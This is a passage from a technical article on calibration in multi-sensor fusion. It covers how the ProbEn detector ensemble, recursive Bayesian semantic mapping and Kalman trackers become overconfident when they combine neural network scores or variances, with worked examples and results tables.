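ProbEn therefore multiplies the two scores for each class, divides by the class prior and normalises. With M detectors, the product contains the prior M times, so the rule divides by p(y) to the power M − 1.

A softmax score is proportional to the exponential of its logit, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. So if every class has the same prior, the rule is equivalent to adding the two networks' logits and applying softmax once.

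Chen and colleagues give the example of a person whom the RGB detector scores 0.80 and the thermal detector 0.70. ProbEn multiplies the scores for each class, which gives 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 for "person" and 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 for "background", so the fused score is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06) = 0.90. When the detectors agree like this, only ProbEn gives a score higher than both of theirs, since averaging would give 0.75 and keeping the higher score would give 0.80.

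In the same scene, the RGB detector scores a second person 0.85 and the thermal detector misses them. ProbEn keeps the score at 0.85. The justification is that p(y | x₁) is the right probability when there is no second measurement. The person both cameras detected then ranks first, at 0.90 against 0.85, whereas averaging would rank that person second.

This treatment of missing detections is questionable, because the thermal camera did record the spot and its detector found nothing there. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 fuse to 0.50, but if the thermal detector drops its weak box, the fused score rises to 0.95. A miss is evidence and has its own likelihood ratio. If the thermal detector finds 90% of pedestrians and reports a box at 5% of empty spots, the ratio for a miss is 0.10 / 0.95, which would lower the second person's score from 0.85 to 0.37. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate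 Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) goes to the other extreme and counts a missing box as a score of 0. That works in an average, but in ProbEn's product a single zero would make the fused score zero regardless of the other detectors' scores.

### Two overconfident networks

Now suppose that both networks' logits are twice too large, so that each needs a temperature of 2. The log-odds of 0.80 and 0.70 are 1.39 and 0.85. Halving them gives calibrated scores of 0.67 and 0.60, and the halved log-odds sum to 1.12, a fused probability of 0.75. ProbEn gives 0.90 from the uncalibrated scores, so the planner receives a 10% chance that nobody is there when the correct figure is 25%. The RGB network's odds are too high by a factor of 2.0 and the thermal network's by 1.5. Fusion multiplies these errors, so the fused odds are too high by a factor of 3.1.

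| | RGB | Thermal | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as delivered | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Calibrated scores | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The factor of 2 is invented, but the direction of the error is realistic for this system. Chen and colleagues use Faster R-CNN detectors, and *From Black-box to White-box* found that such a detector's boxes were quite well calibrated before duplicates were removed and overconfident afterwards. ProbEn uses the boxes left after duplicates are removed, and where several boxes from one camera overlap, it takes the highest-scoring one.

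### Results on KAIST and FLIR

Chen and colleagues tested ProbEn on two collections of street images. In one of them, KAIST, a beam-splitter aligns the RGB and thermal images, and the task is to find pedestrians. Performance is measured by the log-average miss rate. To compute it, the tester sets the score threshold so that the detector produces a given number of false alarms per image, records the share of pedestrians it misses, and averages that share over nine rates between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image.

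The FLIR dataset has labels for people, cars and bicycles, but only on the thermal images, and its two cameras are poorly aligned. Chen and colleagues therefore had no RGB detector to fuse. They combined a thermal detector with two networks that each take both images as input, and measured average precision (AP, higher is better). The table gives results without fusion of box positions.

| Method | KAIST miss rate, day | KAIST, night | KAIST, all | FLIR AP |
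|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB detector alone | 14.6% | 27.4% | 18.7% | – |
| Thermal detector alone | 24.6% | 7.8% | 19.0% | 79.2% |
| Average of scores | 21.7% | 15.2% | 19.5% | 82.7% |
| Average of logits | 18.8% | 11.7% | 16.3% | – |
| Higher score | 13.3% | 6.4% | 10.8% | 83.1% |
| ProbEn | 10.2% | 5.5% | 8.6% | 83.3% |

On KAIST, combining the scores with ProbEn misses a fifth fewer pedestrians than keeping the higher score, and averaging the scores is worse than using either camera alone. On FLIR, the choice of rule makes little difference.

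The row for averaged logits best shows the effect of scale. An average of two logits is half their sum, so averaging and ProbEn rank the pedestrians that both cameras detected in the same order. They differ only in how they rank those pedestrians against the ones that a single camera detected, and that alone reduces the miss rate from 16.3% with averaging to 8.6% with ProbEn.

Averaging can work well where this competition is absent. In *Strip-Fusion*, Kanu-Asiegbu (2026) found that averaging the visible and thermal scores gave better results than taking the higher one. The method builds its fused output from matched pairs, which probably explains the difference from the KAIST results.

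The miss rate fell further, to 7.7%, when Chen and colleagues added a third network that takes both images as input and also fused the box positions. When they replaced their third network with GAFF, a published detector, it fell to 5.1%, against 6.5% for the best earlier method. A third network that uses the same two images can hardly make errors that are independent of the first two networks' errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that ProbEn works well even when conditional independence fails. Their results support this for finding pedestrians, but do not show that the fused probabilities are accurate. If a third score of 0.80 only repeats evidence from the first two, as nearly identical video frames do, the probability in the example should stay at 0.90, but ProbEn raises it to 0.97.

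Learned weights could in principle correct for such overlap by giving correlated detectors less influence. Chen and colleagues tried logistic regression on the two logits. They describe it as slightly better than ProbEn, but in their table its miss rate is higher (9.1% against ProbEn's 8.6%).

### Why average precision hides miscalibration

To compute AP, a tester sorts all detections of a class by score and calculates precision and recall at each position in the list. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It depends only on the order of the scores, so any correction that preserves that order leaves AP unchanged. The same is true of the miss rate on KAIST, because the number of false alarms determines the threshold.

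Kuzucu and colleagues report that a detector called D-DETR had an AP of 44.1% and a D-ECE of 12.8% on COCO photographs. Isotonic regression fitted on other COCO images reduced the D-ECE to 1.3%, but the same method fitted on images from a different collection raised it from 12.8% to 14.2%. AP was 44.1% in all three cases.

Suppose the prior is uniform and both networks' logits are twice as large as they should be. Their sums are then also twice as large, as is the logit of every pedestrian that only one camera detected. Halving all these logits changes the 0.90 and 0.85 in the earlier example to 0.75 and 0.70, but keeps the scores in the same order. Even after fusion, the overconfident system and the calibrated one would therefore get identical results on KAIST.

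Correcting the scores can change the ranking when the detectors have different errors. Suppose the RGB scores are calibrated and only the thermal logits are wrong, at twice as large as they should be. One person scores 0.80 in RGB and 0.70 in thermal, which fuse to 0.90. A thermal detection elsewhere has no RGB match and scores 0.95, so it ranks first. Halving the thermal logits lowers the person's fused score to 0.86 and the lone detection's score to 0.81, so the person now ranks first. The correction doesn't change the thermal detector's own AP, but it can change the AP of the fused list.

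In *MOCAE*, Oksuz, Kuzucu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect with three detectors on the same COCO photographs. They pooled the detections and, where boxes overlapped, kept the one with the highest score. RS R-CNN was slightly less accurate than the other two detectors but gave much higher scores, so it supplied 96.5% of the final detections. The combination had an AP of 43.4%, hardly better than the best single detector's 43.2%.

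Oksuz and colleagues then recalibrated each detector with isotonic regression. Each detector's own AP changed by at most 0.1 points, but the combination's AP rose to 44.7%, and each detector now contributed 26% to 40% of the detections. They fitted the scores to the expected overlap with the true box rather than the probability that an object is present. Such scores are suitable for choosing between overlapping boxes, but a Bayesian filter would need a different correction.

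The recalibration in ProbEn has a similarly limited aim. Chen and colleagues note that adjusting one of the two detectors is enough, since only the ratio of their temperatures affects the order of detections. Varying the thermal detector's temperature barely improved the miss rate. They attribute this to the two detectors sharing an architecture, a loss function and labels, which already made their scores comparable. For GAFF, which others had trained differently, temperature scaling and shifting the logits each had a large effect on the miss rate.

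However, scores can be comparable without being calibrated. Two detectors whose logits are both twice as large as they should be would still pass this test. Tuning the temperature for the lowest miss rate improves the list of detections, but it does not justify giving a planner the fused 0.90 as a probability.

### The class prior

The question of the prior arose in speech recognition long before ProbEn. Around 1990, Bourlard and Morgan used a neural network to estimate which phoneme each short frame of speech belonged to, and passed its outputs to a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that assembles frames into words. Dividing these outputs, which were posteriors, by the phoneme frequencies in the training data made frame classification slightly worse than using them unchanged, but it improved word recognition rates substantially, sometimes by 10–20%. A component can therefore perform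 well by itself and still pass the wrong quantity to the next one.

Speech recognition systems still use the division. *HMM vs. CTC for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) applies it and raises the posterior, the prior and the transition probability to tuned powers, which proved essential for good results. The power on the posterior acts as a temperature, so this practice corrects the scale of the scores as well as their prior.

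Chen and colleagues, by contrast, assume a uniform prior by default, even on imbalanced data. FLIR's training set has 39,372 cars, 21,744 people and 3,806 bicycles. They write in the main text that dividing by the prior helps marginally, but in their appendix experiment the uniform prior did better than one computed from these counts. They tried a range of values for the background class, which has no natural count. The computed prior's strong effect may be part of the reason. With three detectors, the rule divides by the square of the prior, which favours bicycles over cars by a factor of about 107.

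AP is in any case a poor test of the prior. For a detector with one object class, the prior adds the same constant to the log-odds of every pair of matched detections, so it cannot reorder those pairs and only moves them relative to detections from a single camera. But it can change the fused probability a great deal. If 10% of candidate boxes contain a person, the calibrated scores of 0.67 and 0.60 from the earlier example fuse to 0.96 instead of 0.75. ProbEn's 0.90 would then be too low, even though both networks are overconfident.

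### Box positions and places in the image

ProbEn can also combine the two boxes. It treats each predicted box as the centre of a Gaussian distribution with one variance σ² for all its coordinates, and averages the boxes, weighting each by 1/σ². Most detectors do not output a variance, so one version of the method sets σ² to 1 divided by the class score. The weights then equal the scores, so boxes scored 0.80 and 0.70 get 53% and 47% of the total weight.

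Deriving a box's variance from its class score assumes that a detector with a higher score also locates the object more accurately. But a partly hidden pedestrian may be easy to classify while the edges of the box are uncertain, and a blurred shape may be easy to locate but hard to classify. The score also fixes the absolute size of the error. A score of 0.80 implies a standard deviation of 1.1 pixels, whether the person fills half the image or only a few pixels. This does not harm the average, which depends only on the ratio of the two variances, but a tracking filter that took the variance literally would give the box far too much weight.

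Chen and colleagues describe this version as marginally better than a plain average of the boxes, but none of their overall results on KAIST or FLIR shows an advantage. With ProbEn's fused scores, the miss rate on KAIST was 8.67% for score weights and 8.58% for the plain average. Training the detectors to predict a variance for each box gave the lowest miss rate of the three, 8.50%. *Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026), which combines colour and infrared images to find drones, still uses raw confidence scores to weight its average of the box centres.

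Küppers and colleagues found that class scores are also less well calibrated towards the edges of the image. This problem is worse in fusion if the cameras have different fields of view. A pedestrian near the edge of a narrow thermal image may be in the middle of a wide colour image, so the two scores for that person need different corrections.

Küppers and colleagues extended Platt scaling to use the position and size of the box as well as the score. They fitted the corrections on 70% of the COCO validation images and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. Including position made little difference. Faster R-CNN's D-ECE, measured in bins of score and position, fell from 18.9% to 5.2% with a correction based on the score alone, and to 5.3% with one that also used position.

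Box size mattered far more for SSD, another common detector. In bins of score and size, its D-ECE was 11.4% before correction, 10.7% after a correction based on the score alone, and 4.7% after the best correction that also used size. Each measurement divides the detections among 512 bins, so part of the remaining 4.7% is probably chance. An engineer with limited data should probably add box size to the correction before adding position.

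### Measuring the likelihood ratio directly

Another approach converts each score into a likelihood ratio instead of treating it as a probability. Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) do this in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* to fuse a camera detector with a lidar (laser scanner) detector. They ran each detector on 4,488 labelled clear-weather frames from the KITTI driving dataset. For each detector, they collected the scores of boxes that matched a pedestrian and the scores of boxes in empty areas, and smoothed each set into a density curve. The likelihood ratio for a score of 0.8 is the height of the first curve at 0.8 divided by the height of the second. *Probabilistic Fusion for Pedestrian Detection from Thermal and Colour Images* (2022) also models likelihoods from the detectors' scores in this way.

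This measures the quantity that Bayes' rule uses, so it corrects the scale of the scores and removes the network's built-in prior in one step. It still relies on conditional independence, and the curves hold only for conditions like those in which the engineer collected the scores. In clear weather, the fused detector of Venkatachalam and colleagues had an AP of 0.59, against 0.45 for lidar and 0.43 for the camera. In simulated fog with a visibility of 30 metres, AP fell to 0.20 for lidar alone and 0.43 for the fused detector.

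Venkatachalam and colleagues then trained a small network that takes the image around each detection as input and adds a correction to each sensor's log-likelihood ratio. This raised the AP from 0.43 to 0.50 in the thickest fog and from 0.49 to 0.56 over all conditions. The result shows that the original ratios had errors in fog that differed between sensors or places, since a scale error common to all of them would not have affected the AP. They evaluate only AP, so it is unknown whether the corrected ratios give accurate probabilities.

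Testing each detector separately would not show whether the fused score is calibrated. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites a 2021 result by Wu and Gales that an ensemble of individually calibrated models can be underconfident. ProbEn multiplies the detectors' scores, so its result can be overconfident when the detectors share evidence. The practical remedy is to measure the fused score's calibration on held-out scenes that both cameras recorded, and to fit a final correction on those scenes. Detections from one camera need a separate check from detections made by both, because the same score of 0.9 can have a different error rate in each case.

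## Indoor 3D maps: multiplying scores over many video frames

A robot moving through a building may see the same chair in hundreds of video frames, and its neural network scores the chair in each one. Mapping software often multiplies these scores as if their errors were independent, as ProbEn does with scores from two cameras at one moment. Independence is much less plausible for hundreds of frames from one camera and one network than for two different kinds of camera.

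The scores go into a semantic map, a 3D model of the rooms that stores a class such as chair, wall or floor for each location. Many of these maps divide space into small cubes called voxels and keep a list of class scores for each voxel. Robots use semantic maps to search for objects, and *Coverage and exploration planning with semantically informed maps* (Correia Marques, 2025) used one to plan disinfection with ultraviolet light.

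### The recursive Bayesian update

The robot's camera records colour and depth. For each frame, a segmentation network gives every pixel a list of softmax scores, one per class. The software knows where the camera was, so it can work out which pixel shows a given voxel and look up the scores there. It then multiplies the voxel's stored scores by the new ones, class by class:

new map score for class k = (old map score for k × frame score for k) / Z

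where Z is the sum of these products over all classes, so that the new scores sum to 1. This is the recursive Bayesian update, which McCormac and colleagues brought to semantic mapping in 2017 with a system called SemanticFusion. It is cheap, because the software stores one list per voxel however many frames arrive. Canh, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, a survey of the field, still call probabilistic fusion of this kind the dominant approach for dense maps. They write that it averages out the network's noise over multiple independent observations.

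The formula also assumes all classes are equally common. The survey gives a second version that adds each class's log-odds without subtracting the prior log-odds, which makes the result too low when there are many classes. Suppose there are 20 equally common classes and two frames each score "chair" 0.3 and spread the rest evenly over the other 19 classes. Multiplying the lists gives a chair probability of 0.78, while the second version gives 0.16.

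### Counting the same evidence many times

*On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) describes a calibrated network that scores two classes 0.49 and 0.51 from each of 50 nearby viewpoints. A single frame gives odds of 0.51/0.49, or 1.04, for the second class. Multiplying the odds from all 50 frames gives 7.4, a probability of 88%. A camera running at 30 frames a second collects 50 frames in under two seconds, and after 200 such frames the probability is 99.97%.

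The figure of 88% would be correct if the errors in the 50 frames were independent, but if the frames are near copies of each other, the probability is still 51%. Similarly, the ten frames scored 0.7 each in the earlier example fuse to 0.9998, although the right answer is 0.7 if all ten share one error. In a map with 1,000 voxels like that, the fused scores imply about 0.2 wrong labels, while the real number would be 300.

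Real video lies somewhere between these extremes, and even a small shared error limits how confident the map should be. Suppose one chair in ten has an odd shape that makes the network classify it as a sofa from every angle, one sofa in ten is likewise classified as a chair, and all other errors are independent. More frames remove the effect of the independent errors, but the correct probability of a chair can never rise above 0.9. The recursive Bayesian update exceeds 0.9 after three frames scored 0.7 and approaches 1 as more such frames are added.

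Marques and colleagues list several other causes of overconfidence in maps. A robot may see a sofa from one side only, or stay in one spot and collect many frames from the same angle. Both produce long runs of frames with the same error. Mistakes in the map's geometry can also assign wall pixels to a chair voxel.

A single frame can also outweigh many others. Suppose there are two classes, and nine frames score "chair" 0.7 while one blurred frame scores it 0.0001. Multiplying the scores for each class and normalizing gives "chair" a probability of only 0.17. Software usually adds a small constant to every score before multiplying, which limits the effect but does not remove it.

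Any constant bias in the scores also grows with the number of frames. Roddick and Cipolla (2020), in *Predicting Semantic Map Representations from Images using Pyramid Occupancy Networks*, apply a similar update to street maps for driving, adding a network's logits over several cameras and 20 seconds of video. To counter overconfidence, they train the network to output values near 0.5 for places it cannot see. But they also give occupied cells extra weight in the training loss to help the network learn to find small objects such as pedestrians. If occupied cells count three times as much as empty ones, even an ideal network's odds are three times too high. After ten frames, the combined odds are about 59,000 times too high, unless the prior that the software subtracts for each frame includes the same factor.

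### Calibrated images, overconfident maps

Marques and colleagues tested whether calibrating the network would fix the map. They used ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans with labelled 3D reconstructions, and two segmentation networks. Segformer is a transformer that takes colour images, and ESANet is a convolutional network that takes colour and depth. Both were pretrained on other datasets, and the researchers fine-tuned them on ScanNet's 20 classes.

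They fitted two temperatures on 21 scenes and built maps of 100 other scenes with the recursive Bayesian update. One temperature minimised the calibration error of the pixels in the images, as in ordinary temperature scaling, and the other minimised the error of the voxels in the finished map.

Ordinary ECE would mostly reflect walls and floors, which fill far more voxels than other classes. Marques and colleagues therefore group the voxels by true class, compute the gap between score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

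| Network | Temperature fitted on | Pixel error | Map error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segformer | none | 0.124 | 0.451 |
| Segformer | images | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Segformer | fused map | 0.546 | 0.176 |
| ESANet | none | 0.187 | 0.292 |
| ESANet | images | 0.159 | 0.294 |
| ESANet | fused map | 0.656 | 0.177 |

Calibrating the scores on individual images improved the pixel scores slightly but did not change the maps. Calibrating the map cut its error by more than half for Segformer and by about 40% for ESANet, but made the pixel scores far worse. A system can therefore be overconfident even when one of its components is calibrated, and testing that component alone will not reveal the problem.

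The arithmetic of the update explains both results. Multiplying scores adds logits, so dividing every frame's logits by a temperature is the same as dividing their sum. Suppose a voxel appears in 100 frames and the network scores "chair" 0.7 in each. The log-odds add up to 85, and a temperature of 1.2, which might be about right for the images, reduces them to 71. Both values correspond to a probability of practically 1. Bringing the voxel back to 0.7 requires a temperature of 100, which would turn a single frame's 0.7 into 0.502. A component that reads single frames, such as an obstacle detector, should therefore not use scores corrected for the map.

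A single temperature also cannot work for every voxel, because the right value depends on how many frames show the voxel and how similar those frames are. At a temperature of 100, a voxel seen in ten such frames gets 0.52, and one seen in 1,000 frames gets 0.9998.

Marques and colleagues conclude that a network's overconfidence on individual images contributes only a little to overconfidence in the map. This is convincing for these two networks, but both were only mildly miscalibrated, so the experiment doesn't show how a badly overconfident network would affect the map. It also doesn't separate the effect of double counting from the effects of outliers and geometric errors.

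The absolute size of the map error can also mislead, because splitting voxels by their true class makes even calibrated scores look wrong. If 80% of the voxels scored 0.8 for "chair" are chairs and the rest are sofas, the gap is 0.2 for the chairs and 0.8 for the sofas, which averages 0.5 across the two classes. The measure also gives a rare class the same weight as the floor, so a temperature that minimises it may leave the scores of common classes too low. Comparing rows is still informative, since all three maps of each network cover the same scenes.

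### Averaging and other fusion rules

Some mapping systems abandoned multiplication years before these measurements. *Fusion++* (2018) reports that multiplying scores often made class probabilities too confident to be useful for ranking objects, so it averages them instead. *MID-Fusion* (2018) also averages scores for this reason. Other options are the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores of all T frames and takes the T-th root before rescaling, and voting, in which each frame counts only for its top class. The table applies the four rules to two-class examples.

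| Frame scores for one class | Product | Average | Geometric mean | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 frames at 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 10 frames at 0.7 | 0.9998 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 9 frames at 0.7, one at 0.0001 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Averaging handles the outlier best. The geometric mean gives a less extreme score than the product, which can lower the confidence of wrong labels in the map. It does not correct those labels, because taking a root does not change which class scores highest, so it always picks the same class as the product.

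Unlike the product, both means are underconfident when the frames have independent errors. If the robot walks around the chair and the errors in its ten frames are independent, the right answer is 0.9998, but both means stay at 0.7 however many views it collects. Both means assume that all frames are copies of one frame, which is probably closer to the truth for video than assuming they are independent.

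Marques and colleagues tested the methods on 100 ScanNet scans. Averaging generally did well on the class-averaged error, a second version of ECE and the Brier score. Across all methods, they saw a clear trade-off between calibration and label accuracy. Using a separate temperature for each class often greatly reduced accuracy, sometimes for only a modest gain in calibration.

They also built a learned rule called GLFS, which can behave like any of the others. One fitted number, ε, sets how much each new frame adds. If all frames have equal weight, T frames count as 1 + ε(T − 1) independent ones. Setting ε = 1 therefore gives the product, and ε = 0 gives the geometric mean. With ε = 0.1, ten frames scored 0.7 count as 1.9 independent frames and fuse to 0.83. A second number sets how much of the plain average is mixed in. GLFS also weights each frame by the predicted class, the distance to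 the camera and the angle at which the camera sees the surface, because networks make more errors from some positions than others.

The researchers fitted all these numbers together on finished maps, using a loss that combines log loss and calibration error. The version Marques and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2024 has only 525 learned parameters and runs in real time. It usually beat the other rules in either accuracy or calibration. Like any recalibration, it depends on the data used to fit it, so a value of ε fitted to people scanning rooms by hand may be wrong for a robot that stands still for minutes.

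*VEOcc* (2026) follows the same principle during training. It applies log loss to the voxel scores after the fusion step, so the network and the fusion step are trained together.

Most newer systems still gain confidence from repeated frames, though their rules vary. *SC-Explorer* (2022), which predicts the hidden parts of a scene, replaces the network's confidence with a constant for each class, the share of that class's predictions that were right on held-out data. This corrects the scale of the scores in a single frame, but the software still adds the log-odds from every frame. *SLIM-VDB* (2025) counts how often the network chose each class and assumes that the observations are independent. If each of 20 classes starts with a count of 1, ten frames that all say "chair" give a probability of 0.37, and 1,000 frames give 0.98. Confidence grows much more slowly than when scores are multiplied,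 but nearly identical frames still push it towards 1.

*Active Robotic Perception for Disease Detection and Mapping in Apple Trees* (Feddock, Yandun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for an orchard robot that maps disease. When a new frame agrees with the stored label, the robot averages the old and new confidence and adds a fixed boost. When the labels differ, it keeps the more confident label and reduces its confidence. With a boost of 0.05, a long run of agreeing frames scored 0.7 settles at 0.8. The rule avoids runaway confidence, but it doesn't calibrate the 0.8 to how often such labels are correct.

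### Giving less weight to uncertain frames

A fusion rule can also give less weight to frames on which the network is less trustworthy. *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping* (Morilla-Cabello, Mur-Labadia and colleagues, 2023) still multiplies scores across frames, but runs the network 32 times on each image with random parts of the network switched off. Where the 32 outputs disagree, the image probably differs from the training data, so the frame gets a smaller exponent in the product. An exponent of 0.5, for instance, makes a frame count as half a frame.

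They also average every list of scores with a uniform distribution, giving the original scores 70% of the weight and the uniform distribution 30%. With two classes, this turns 0.7 into 0.64 and 0.0001 into 0.15. In the example with one bad frame, the product then rises from 0.17 to 0.97 because the other nine frames now outweigh the bad one.

The researchers made the test hard by training the network on one kind of data and building maps from another. They measured the intersection over union (IoU) between the map's labels and the true labels, averaged over classes.

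| Fusion rule | Simulated office and house | Three ScanNet scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of scores | 32.3% | 20.8% |
| Vote | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Bayesian product | 36.1% | 25.8% |
| Product with mixing only | 39.4% | 25.9% |
| Product with weighting only | 38.8% | 30.1% |
| Product with both | 42.0% | 30.0% |

On the real scenes, nearly all the gain came from the weights, and it varied by class. The IoU rose from 29% to 42% for beds but fell from 32% to 13% for television sets. Averaging came last in both tests. This fits the trade-off that Marques and colleagues found, since a rule that improves the probabilities may still pick the wrong class more often.

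Morilla-Cabello and colleagues did not measure calibration, and their method does not directly prevent double counting. The most trusted frame has an exponent of 1, so ten equally trusted frames still count as ten independent ones. The mixing step lowers the fused score for ten frames at 0.7 from 0.9998 to 0.997. If a network is consistently wrong about a chair, its 32 outputs per image may also agree, and then the weights don't help. Marques and colleagues say that running the network that many times per image is poorly suited to real-time mapping. *EvidMTL* (2025) also weights views by uncertainty, but trains one network to predict the uncertainty along with the depth and class.

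### Whether better maps help a robot find things

Marques and colleagues say that better calibrated maps help a robot find objects. They tested this with PEANUT, a program that steers a simulated robot through unfamiliar homes to find objects such as chairs. They gave PEANUT maps built with either averaging or the Bayesian product, tuned its settings on 500 search tasks, and tested it on 500 others.

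The experiment does not support the claim. The robot succeeded in 60.4% of the tasks with averaging and 59.6% with the Bayesian product, a difference of four tasks in 500. The standard error of each rate is 2.2 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size in either direction. If the two sets of runs were independent, detecting a true difference of 0.8 points with any confidence would take about 30,000 tasks per method. The original program, which detects objects in single images without needing a fused 3D map, also succeeded in 59.6%. Path efficiency was practically equal for the two fused maps, at 0.312 for averaging and 0.314 for the product.

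Replacing Segformer's labels with perfect ones raised the original program's success rate to 72.4%, an increase far too large to be due to chance, so correct labels matter for this task. There is still room for improvement, since human experts succeeded in 98% of such searches on average in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025).

The test design may have hidden some of the benefit of calibration. The program declares an object found when its map score passes a threshold, and the researchers tuned that threshold for each map. For voxels seen in ten similar frames, a threshold of 0.9998 on the product is equivalent to 0.7 on the average. Tuning the threshold therefore compensates for much of the overconfidence when the decision is yes or no. In addition, the part of the program that predicts where to look next had learned from other maps, and the researchers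 had no time to retrain it on the new ones.

*Uncertainty-Informed Active Perception for Open Vocabulary Object Goal Navigation* (Bajpai, Rückin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search robot that uses uncertainty more directly. Its map stores an estimate of how relevant each place is to the search, along with a variance, and the robot weighs promising places against uncertain ones. Its success rates were comparable to those of the best existing methods, and its main advantage was that it didn't need hand-tuned text prompts. The variance comes from the disagreement between wordings of the prompt on one image. The map update treats each frame as new evidence, so ten nearly identical frames cut the variance to about a tenth of a single frame's, just as they inflate a class score.

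Overconfidence should do more harm when a robot decides when it has seen enough. In *Map Space Belief Prediction for Manipulation-Enhanced Mapping*, Marques, Dengler and colleagues (2025) study a robot arm that maps a cluttered shelf and can either move its camera or push objects aside. It chooses the action it expects to yield the most information, and they warn that an overconfident map can lead it to explore badly or stop too early. Entropy is the standard measure of what remains to be learned about a voxel. For a two-class voxel, multiplying the scores from ten near copies of one frame raises a probability of 0.7 to 0.9998 and cuts the entropy from 0.88 bits to 0.003, so the robot would have almost no reason to look again.

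Their solution is to train neural networks to predict the whole updated map after each view or push, with calibrated uncertainty. In simulation, the robot mapped shelves more accurately than earlier systems. Some of those systems used the same learned updates, so the comparison is a better test of the planner than of calibration. *MS-MEM* (2026) builds on these networks and uses their predictions to estimate how much each possible action would reveal.

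## Object tracking: a Kalman filter fed with a network's own error estimates

A vehicle in traffic has to track moving people and cars. Its tracker, usually a Kalman filter, estimates each object's position and how wrong that position may be. The error estimate depends on the error variance of each measurement. Engineers used to measure this variance, but a neural network can now predict it for each detection. These predictions can be overconfident, just as scores can.

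### The filter in one dimension

Take a pedestrian's distance from the car. The filter stores an estimate of that distance and a variance P, the expected squared error of the estimate. In each frame, a motion model first predicts the new distance, and P grows by the process noise Q, an allowance for movements that the model cannot foresee. The detector then delivers a measured distance with an error variance R, and the filter computes the Kalman gain K and updates both numbers:

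K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

If R is much smaller than P, the gain is close to 1 and the filter's new estimate is close to the measurement, whereas if R is much larger, the gain is close to 0 and the estimate stays close to the prediction. With several quantities, such as position, size and speed, P and R become covariance matrices, but the calculation works the same way.

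The innovation is the difference between the measurement and the prediction. If P and R are right, its variance is P + R. Many trackers use this variance to decide which detections could belong to which object. Their gate discards a measurement if the squared innovation divided by P + R exceeds a limit. In one dimension, a limit of 6.63 keeps 99% of genuine measurements.

The filter computes its new variance from P, Q and R alone, so the variance is the same however far off the measurements turn out to be. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) lists known noise covariances among the filter's assumptions. It adds that trackers often relax these assumptions and still get satisfactory results.

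### Where R comes from

An engineer can measure R for a traditional sensor on a bench. *f-Cal* (Bhatt, Mani and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure: choose a family of distributions for the noise, take many readings of one known state, and fit the distribution to them. This doesn't work for a network that locates pedestrians in images, because the error differs from one image to the next and nobody can set up a bench test for every possible image.

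Most trackers use one fixed measurement noise covariance, R, for all detections, according to *Deep LG-Track* (2025). R is commonly set to the detector's mean squared error on labelled data, according to Küppers's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023). That value is right on average, but it is too small for a distant, half-hidden pedestrian and too large for a near one.

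Some trackers adjust R with the detection score. *A Modular Pipeline for 3D Object Tracking Using RGB Cameras* (2025) multiplies the measurement's standard deviation by (2 − score)^10. Lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.8 makes the variance 5.7 times larger, so a modest calibration error in the score causes a large error in R.

The more principled method gives the detector an extra output for the variance σ² of each box coordinate. Engineers train it with the Gaussian log-likelihood, whose negative gives this loss for a true position y and a predicted position μ:

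loss = ½ × [(y − μ)² / σ² + log σ²]

The first term penalises variances that are too small for the error, and the second penalises large ones. For a group of images with the same σ², the loss is lowest when σ² equals their mean squared error. But as with log loss in classification, the network fits σ² to its errors on the training images. If the boxes are typically 0.3 m off on training images and 1 m off on new ones, the network learns to output about 0.09 m², but the correct variance for new images is about 1 m².

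### A variance ten times too small

Suppose the filter's prediction has a variance P of 4 m² and the detector's real error variance is 1 m², but the network outputs R = 0.1 m². The gain is then 4/4.1 = 0.976 instead of 0.8, and the filter computes a new variance of 0.098 m². The real variance follows from the errors that go into the new estimate:

real variance = (1 − K)² × 4 + K² × 1 = 0.95 m²

The correct filter would have reached 0.80 m². The estimate is barely worse than that, but the filter's computed variance is about ten times too small.

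In the next frame, let the process noise be 0.1 m² and the gate 99%. The table compares the two filters.

| | R = 1 m² (correct) | R = 0.1 m² (overconfident) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance after the first update, computed | 0.80 m² | 0.098 m² |
| Variance after the first update, real | 0.80 m² | 0.95 m² |
| Innovation variance in the next frame, computed | 1.90 m² | 0.30 m² |
| Innovation variance in the next frame, real | 1.90 m² | 2.05 m² |
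| Largest innovation the gate accepts | 3.55 m | 1.41 m |
| Genuine measurements rejected | 1% | 33% |

The overconfident filter discards a third of the correct detections of this pedestrian. In many trackers, a detection that matches no existing track starts a new one, so the same person may have two tracks, one of them extrapolated from old data.

The loss of accuracy also grows with time. If the process noise stays at 0.1 m² and there is no gate, the overconfident filter's computed variance settles at 0.06 m², but its real variance settles at 0.46 m², compared with 0.27 m² for the correct filter. The overconfident filter follows the noise in each measurement instead of averaging over many measurements.

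### Testing a filter for consistency

A filter is consistent if its computed variances match its real squared errors. The standard test is the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), which in one dimension is the squared error of the estimate divided by the computed variance. The average NEES should equal the number of quantities tested, which is 1 in one dimension. In the example, the average after the first update is 0.95/0.098, or 9.8.

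NEES requires the true position, which is available only in labelled data. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) divides the squared innovation by P + R, so an engineer can compute it on the road without labels. NIS averages 6.9 instead of 1 for the overconfident filter in the table.

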